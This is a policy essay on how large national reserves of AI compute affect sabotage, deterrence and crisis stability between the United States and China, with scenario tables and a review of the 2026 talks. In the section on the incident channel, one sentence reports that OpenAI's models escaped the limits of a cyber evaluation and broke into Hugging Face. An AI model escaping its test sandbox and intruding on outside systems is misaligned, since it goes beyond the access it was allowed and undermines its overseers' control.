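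He thinks compute is still centralized enough to be fairly easy to sabotage, and adds that an attacker might not need to destroy anything. If China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust that model with military tasks. A reserve would help in that case, because its owner could train a replacement from an earlier copy if the owner knew which copy was clean.

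Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage can restrain states only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so secure that foreign governments can't watch and disrupt them. They think the potential for sabotage is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they don't assume this will last.

### The delay from Stuxnet

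The best-known sabotage of a strategic program is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until outsiders discovered it in 2010. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years.

Other experts were doubtful. The worm seems to have ruined about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant, and Iran replaced them. Its production of enriched uranium did not collapse, and its stockpile kept growing. The official estimate may still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but no one can observe what Iran would have done without the worm. A government that sabotaged an AI project would have the same trouble judging whether it had delayed the project by two years or two months.

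An eighteen-month delay would be decisive in a dash. In the earlier estimate, a dash by the United States gave it a 10.5-month lead over China. Each month of delay shortens that lead by a month, so an eighteen-month delay would put China more than seven months ahead if its own dash continued undisturbed. If the United States could move the work to another site in three weeks, it would keep a lead of almost ten months.

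Stuxnet may also be unusual. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. But that record mostly predates AI systems that are good at hacking. The same systems can also find and repair weaknesses, and it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

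### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

More direct evidence comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three data centers owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

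The drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and landed close to one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from putting out fires. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers meant to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

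On September 15, more than six months after the attack, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup design could withstand. AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the region may be out of service for a year or longer.

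Its customers recovered much sooner. By the time AWS gave up on the data, most had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying what they could still reach. The attack also did no visible harm to Amazon as a whole. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts AWS's second-quarter revenue at $42.2 billion, a record annual rate, and Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. A few drones disabled an entire cloud region, and the company's other regions took over most of its work.

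A training cluster might be harder to replace. Brookings describes such clusters as costly and slow to reconstitute, and a customer's website is far easier to move than a project that needs a million chips in one place. But rebuilding may take less time than the six months without repairs suggest, since Amazon had little reason to rebuild quickly in a war zone. Iran was also already under attack when it launched the drones, so the case shows what such an attack can do but not whether a government at peace would order one.

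The attack has also made defenses more attractive. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centers underground. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the walls. Even so, attacking part of a reserve will probably make the rest harder to attack later.

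### How fast an owner could replace its chips

Barnett and Scher list the time a country would need to make chips and build a data center as an open research question. The few known examples vary widely. In 2024, xAI got the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data center running in 122 days, using an existing factory building. Brookings reports that securing a power connection can take years in some parts of the United States. An owner that lost its chips but kept the building and power lines could therefore recover much faster than one that had to build from scratch.

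The United States is also already adding chips that could replace any that were destroyed. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. At the earlier estimate of 3 million H100-equivalents every two months, the United States adds 1.5 million a month. The table shows how long the country would take to return to 36 million after an attack if it kept adding chips at that pace, and if the pace rose 2.5-fold a year, as sales recently have.

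| Share of US chips destroyed | Recovery at a constant pace | Recovery at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 22 months | 13 months |

Destroying half the country's compute would set the total back by a year or less, though it would be an act of war on a larger scale than any nuclear power has ever suffered. The dash might not slow much, because the 18 million surviving chips are six times what it needs. These figures assume that investors and insurers keep paying for data centers after the attack, or that the government pays instead. If building stopped, the loss could last for many years.

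A rival could make the damage last longer by also interrupting the supply of new chips. Chip factories are slow to replace. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. But a shortage of new chips matters most to a country that doesn't yet have enough for a dash. The United States has about twelve times the amount a dash needs in this example, so losing its supply would keep the reserve from growing but wouldn't stop a dash. Cutting off supply would have done more a few years ago, but a rival would have had much less evidence then that a dash was coming.

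*Against racing to AGI* argues that algorithms and hardware would keep improving while rivals held each other back, until developers no longer needed large data centers to advance the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI development for a while but not to halt it permanently. Sabotage could still gain the years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, but states would have to use them to reach an agreement, since each later round would probably accomplish less.

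### When only open attack is left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most that defenses against covert sabotage could become very good. Governments will probably guard important AI projects more closely as the stakes rise, and a project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. If hacking and other secret methods stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat to fire missiles. A government that wrongly believed a data center was training a dangerous model might then start a nuclear war.

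They add that this could happen even if covert sabotage failed only for some states, or if it still worked but did too little damage. A large reserve can limit the damage in this way even if security doesn't improve. Suppose the owner could continue its dash at any of several sites, and each attempt to disable one works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The rival has a 90% chance of stopping a dash that depends on one site. With five sites its chance is 59%, with ten it is 35%, and with twenty it is 12%. Real sites share software and suppliers, so they may fail together more often than in this example. But most owners would discover a long series of secret attacks before it was over.

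Under the earlier condition, the rival gains from a preventive attack if s × q × V is greater than C. The next table applies this condition to a small and a large reserve, with V set at 100 and invented values for the rest. For each kind of attack, it shows the chance that the attack works, then how likely a successful dash must be for attacking to be better than doing nothing.

| Kind of attack | Attacker's expected loss | Against a small reserve | Against a large reserve |
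|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operation | 1 | Works 30% of the time, worthwhile above 3% | Works 5% of the time, worthwhile above 20% |
| Open strike on a few sites | 10 | Works 60% of the time, worthwhile above 17% | Works 10% of the time, never worthwhile |
| Open strike on most sites | 50 | Unnecessary | Works 60% of the time, worthwhile above 83% |

A large reserve discourages every kind of attack, but especially limited strikes. A mildly worried rival can still try small, covert sabotage, and one that is nearly certain it is about to lose everything may attack most of the country's data centers at once. A rival between these extremes has no good option, because striking a few sites would risk war without stopping the dash. MAIM's escalation ladder depends on intermediate steps like these to show that a government is serious and to give both sides time to negotiate. A limited strike could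 still serve as a warning, but it might also prompt the owner to convert the rest of its chips.

The owner can also respond in kind. If the United States and China each destroyed 2 million of the other's chips, China would lose 40% of its stock and the United States less than 6%. An exchange of limited attacks therefore favors the country with the larger reserve, which gives the country with fewer chips another reason to avoid small attacks. But if that country does attack, it also has a reason to make the attack as large as it can.

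Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much more dangerous the large attacks are. If an attack on most of a country's data centers were ten times as likely to end in nuclear war as a strike on a few, a large reserve would have to prevent more than nine out of ten attacks to reduce the overall risk. That is possible if a rival has to be over 80% sure of a successful dash before it attacks, because a dash would be hard to detect. Preventing that many attacks is less likely in a confrontation where both governments already expect to fight.

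## How the reserve changes a crisis between the United States and China

Taiwan is the issue most likely to bring the United States and China close to fighting. Both would enter that crisis with a reserve of chips, but the American reserve is about seven times as large, so the two governments would fear different things.

### Who gains by moving first

In the earlier estimate, a US dash would finish 10.5 months ahead of the Chinese response. If China dashed first, the United States would still finish 6.5 months ahead. China can't deter an American dash by threatening to match it or win by starting early, so it has to rely on sabotage, theft or an agreement. The United States has less to fear from a Chinese dash, because it can respond and still win.

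Moving first is still worth four months to either country. It would raise the American lead from 6.5 months to 10.5, or cut the Chinese deficit from 10.5 months to 6.5. The four months are the sum of the two countries' detection delays, which the estimate puts at two months each, so anything that helps either side notice a dash sooner makes moving first less attractive.

Whether four months matters depends on how long a monopoly the winner needs. If the winner needs eight months, the United States can win only by dashing first. If three months is enough, the United States would win even after a late start, so fear of a Chinese dash is no reason to hurry.

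The leader may still want to act early if it expects its lead to shrink. Large sales of Nvidia chips to China could cut the 10.5-month lead to about five months. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping export control evasion and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its models on a competitor's outputs. It warns that this opportunity may not last. Anthropic recommends tighter controls, but a president who believed the lead was about to disappear could use the same reasoning to justify a dash.

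China has more reason to fear a dash, but the United States could cripple China's reserve more easily than China could cripple the American one. The next table shows how these differences affect the decision to strike a few data centers. It uses the same invented values for such a strike as before, and a successful dash is again a loss of 100 for the other side.

| | China strikes US data centers | The US strikes Chinese data centers |
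|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other side is dashing | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the dash would succeed | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the strike works | 10% | 60% |
| Expected benefit of striking | 4 | 6 |
| Expected loss from striking | 10 | 10 |

Neither country strikes. China would hold back even if it were certain of an American victory, because a strike with a one-in-ten chance of working is worth 10 at most. The United States would strike if it thought a Chinese dash had more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and a single report of a Chinese breakthrough might persuade it of that. So although China is more threatened, the United States may be more likely to order a limited strike.

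The real difference may be larger, since most Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States are built to carry nuclear warheads, so Washington might mistake even a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear war. Covert sabotage looks worthwhile to both countries in this example because the attacker has so little to lose.

### What Beijing appears to believe

Everything so far assumes that China thinks an American superintelligence is possible and dangerous. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how far China is pursuing AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of the evidence and concludes that Chinese policy is a messy, changing mixture of them all. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley,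 and it may never become one.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American belief in an AI race with China may rest on basic misconceptions about what China wants. It traces the belief to 2017, when China's State Council published a national plan for AI.

Each government can easily find alarming statements by the other. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats this as a declaration that China means to dominate the United States in AI. But a wish to lead global AI diplomacy is weak evidence that China plans a dash. Beijing has at least as much to worry about in American statements. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation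 of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

In his analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This makes sabotage less likely for now, since a government has little reason to attack a project it expects to fail. But if the doubters are wrong, an American success could surprise Beijing. Beijing might also change its mind during a crisis, when it would have little time to negotiate and American data centers would have become harder to disable.

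Delaney still thinks Beijing would probably come to see an American superintelligence as a threat. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments that opposed it, and he doubts Beijing would trust it to hold back once it was dominant. The United States could try to reassure Beijing by training American AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and by blocking anyone who tries to build a system without that rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept this limit. A foreign government would also struggle to verify that the rule worked.

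He gives China some reasons to be calmer. Even if the United States were dominant, disempowering China might divert resources from American growth, end valuable trade or put American cities at risk. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to put it to use at a reasonable price. If Chinese leaders believe these arguments, they have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack. But they would have to keep believing them during a crisis, when people around them would be preparing for the worst.

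### The CNAS report and its reception

In one of its nine recommendations, the report calls for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report also recommends that the United States create diplomatic channels with China and US allies to discuss AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

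The report discusses forceful intervention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but the French site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

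Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, 2026, a week after the report came out. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on *South China Morning Post* reporting. Many readers would have seen only a headline like The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

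The exercise and the intelligence work would look different to Beijing than to Washington. Officials who hold an exercise may conclude that the United States should never strike. But once U.S. agencies decide what they need to know about Chinese data centers, spies start collecting it, and Chinese counterintelligence may catch them. Beijing would then have evidence that Washington was choosing targets, even if Washington only wanted to know whether an attack made sense.

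William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what China might do with them. This is the usual objection to preventive war, and it is especially hard to answer when the data centers are serving ordinary customers.

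Chinese commentators called the proposal to strike Chinese data centers "reckless". 观察者网 (Guancha), a nationalist news site, objected in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that Stokes was using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. 华侨网 said that technological competition is no reason for war. It acknowledged that a think tank doesn't make American policy, but said that open talk of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. 看看新闻, a Shanghai news service, interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute for *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the proposal to American anxiety.

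These articles are written for the public and reveal little about Chinese military planning. All three are about American attacks on China, so they are also poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American dash. They do suggest that discussing strikes openly is likely to build political support in China for hiding or hardening its data centers. Washington could mistake that work for preparation for a dash.

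### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In the hypothetical crisis below, the United States is not planning a dash when the crisis begins.

In the first week, the Chinese coast guard starts stopping ships that trade with Taiwan, and the United States sends two aircraft carriers. The carriers make Beijing fear that Washington will intervene. The coast guard's stops also halt chip shipments, so Washington fears that its reserve will barely grow while Huawei keeps adding to China's. The United States already has far more chips than a dash needs, but its lead seems to be running out, which gives some officials a reason to use that lead early. Beijing could reduce this pressure to act early by letting chip shipments through. It would lose some leverage over Washington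 but could still put pressure on Taiwan in other ways.

In the second week, the president orders a cloud company to turn over 3 million H100-equivalents for intelligence analysis, military logistics and cyber defense. That is about a twelfth of the American stock, and the amount a dash needed in the earlier examples. Satellites show nothing unusual, but cloud prices jump and customers complain publicly that they have lost their servers. Washington fears that its forces will be short of computing power in a war, while Beijing fears that the military explanation is a cover story.

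Suppose Beijing put the chance of a dash at 5% before the order. A dash would require such an order, but a government preparing for war would also have a 40% chance of issuing one for ordinary military reasons. The order should therefore raise Beijing's estimate to only about 12%. In a quiet year, when the chance of an order for ordinary reasons is perhaps 1%, the same order would raise the estimate from 5% to 84%. A requisition is weaker evidence of a dash during a military crisis, even though the crisis makes Beijing more fearful.

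Washington could help by announcing how many chips it was taking, what for and when it would return them. It could also take them from many scattered sites instead of one campus suitable for a huge training run. Beijing would have to take the stated purpose on trust, but it might be able to check some of the locations.

In the third week, American investigators find Chinese malware at power plants that supply several data centers. They had reason to look for it because US agencies warned in 2024 that the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. Washington fears losing its data centers, so it moves researchers from a leading AI company to a guarded site, restricts their contact with outsiders, and gives them some of the requisitioned chips to build a model for cyber defense.

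Beijing sees only that leading researchers have gone quiet and that their company has more chips. If these signs are three times as likely during a dash as during an ordinary military crisis, Beijing's estimate of the chance that a dash is under way rises to 28%. The next table uses an assumed 80% success rate for a US dash and the earlier assumption that covert sabotage of a large reserve is worthwhile when the chance of a successful dash is above 20%.

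| What Beijing has seen | Chance of a dash | Chance of a successful dash | Is covert sabotage worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carriers | 5% | 4% | No |
| The requisition as well | 12% | 9% | No |
| The secrecy as well | 28% | 23% | Yes |
| The secrecy, but the company still serves its customers | 16% | 13% | No |

The last row assumes that a company would be half as likely to keep serving all its customers during a dash as it would be otherwise. Uninterrupted service is fairly weak evidence that no dash is under way, because the government could use other companies' chips, but here it is enough to make sabotage unattractive. Washington could therefore reassure Beijing without revealing any secrets, by keeping the company's ordinary business running. If Beijing removed its malware from the power plants, that could reassure Washington, though Washington might suspect that some malware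 remained.

Suppose neither does so. In the fourth week, Chinese hackers corrupt the company's training run. Washington sees the damage but can't be certain who caused it. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less chance of competing. Some of the president's advisers fear this is the start of a larger campaign and propose converting the rest of the reserve while it still exists.

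The president can refuse because the United States would lose little by waiting. Even if an attacker destroyed the company's main site, the country would still have many times the chips that a dash needs. This is the clearest way a large reserve calms a crisis. But it does not reassure Beijing. China's covert operation has probably failed, and it has no effective way to escalate short of attacking most American data centers.

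Washington could suspend training on the new model and Beijing could halt its intrusions, both for a month, without either having to admit anything. The United States would lose some of its lead, but the pause would set China back much more in a race it expected to lose anyway. If the crisis then ended, Washington could return the chips to their customers, which anyone could check by trying to rent some. Beijing might still worry about any models the company had trained in the meantime.

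If ships exchange fire instead, attacks on data centers become more likely. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish to China once fighting had broken out over Taiwan. In the earlier table, an attack on most American sites lost the attacker 50, largely because it would start a war. Once war had begun, an attack might add only 12 to China's losses. With a 60% chance of working and a 23% chance that a dash would otherwise succeed, the attack would be worth about 14, which is more than the added loss. China would therefore gain by ordering it, and the reserve could widen a war it had not started.

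Secret operations could also make both governments overconfident. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's cyberattacks have already compromised it. In this crisis, both governments might expect to win if the United States were counting on data centers that Chinese malware could shut down, while China was counting on other malware that American investigators had found and disabled.

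### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has asked people to make similar decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises, where they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security advisor leads the discussion, and the group then recommends a course of action.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. The scenario therefore includes something like a Chinese dash, then an opportunity for an American one.

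In both turns, participants argued about whether to believe the technical claims and what would happen if China crossed the threshold first. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, including some that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might weaken crisis stability. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

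All the participants received the same intelligence in each run, yet they recommended very different things. This supports Burdette and Demelash's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology itself. Whether a reserve of a given size is dangerous could therefore depend on who is president. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. No one has a reliable way to do this, so in a real crisis the judgment might depend on which officials were present.

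Participants often recommended helping American companies with more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. The first two would mostly enlarge the reserve, and new data centers and power connections can easily take more than a year. If China were a year from AGI, the U.S. government could get far more from chips already running.

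The exercise can't show how a real crisis would turn out. Six discussions are too few to estimate the chance of a dash or an attack, and participants who choose an aggressive option don't suffer the consequences if it leads to war. All of them play American officials, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would interpret an American move. The scenario also starts with a clear report of China's decision, which skips the hardest problem in a real case, detecting the dash.

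Exercises are more useful for finding out which questions officials can't answer. Rich Girven describes RAND's series as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative. The series includes scenarios named Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. In July 2026, CSIS held a tabletop exercise on AI and cyber threats with members of two House committees, one of which focuses on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

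The exercise Stokes wants could test the effect of a reserve more directly. Organizers could give half the groups a country with 5 million chips and the other half a country with 36 million, keeping everything else the same. They could also have a second team play the Chinese government, with its own incomplete intelligence. If groups with the larger reserve dashed more often, or if their opponents attacked more often, that would be modest evidence that the reserve itself was dangerous. Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about the exercise. If Beijing discovered it through spying, it might think that Washington was rehearsing an intervention rather than studying one.

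### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. By September, fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After that summit, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The phrase "super intelligence" is misleading because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general.

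The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

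The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for a crisis over compute. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped the limits of a cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent that mistake, especially if it came before Chinese investigators found the intrusion themselves.

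Washington could also use the channel to explain a requisition, although nothing the two governments have announced requires it to. The next table compares the main pressures in the Taiwan crisis with what the talks have produced.

| Pressure | What the talks offer so far |
|---|---|
| Beijing mistakes a military requisition for a dash | A channel that could carry an explanation, but no announced duty to give one |
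| Either side mistakes an AI accident for an attack | The incident channel |
| Washington fears that it will lose its data centers | No announced promise to leave them alone |
| Beijing fears that sabotage will soon stop working | Nothing announced |
| Washington fears that its lead will disappear | Nothing announced |
| AI speeds up military decisions | A spoken commitment to keep people involved |

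The talks have mostly dealt with accidents and misunderstandings. They have done little about the incentives that would remain if both governments understood each other perfectly. China would still have fewer chips, and the United States would still have a lead it might lose. An agreement to limit compute or forbid dashes would address those incentives, but it would require much better verification than the two sides have now.

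A duty to report large requisitions would be easier to negotiate. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day in advance, without having to reduce their arsenals or admit inspectors. A similar agreement could require each government to announce when it took over more than, say, half a million H100-equivalents from private companies. China's tighter control over information would make its violations harder to spot, and a country planning a dash would probably lie. But a peaceful government would have a routine way to explain a requisition, and Beijing would have more reason to worry about one that Washington had failed to announce.

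Even a good channel helps only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense chiefs and said that China declined.
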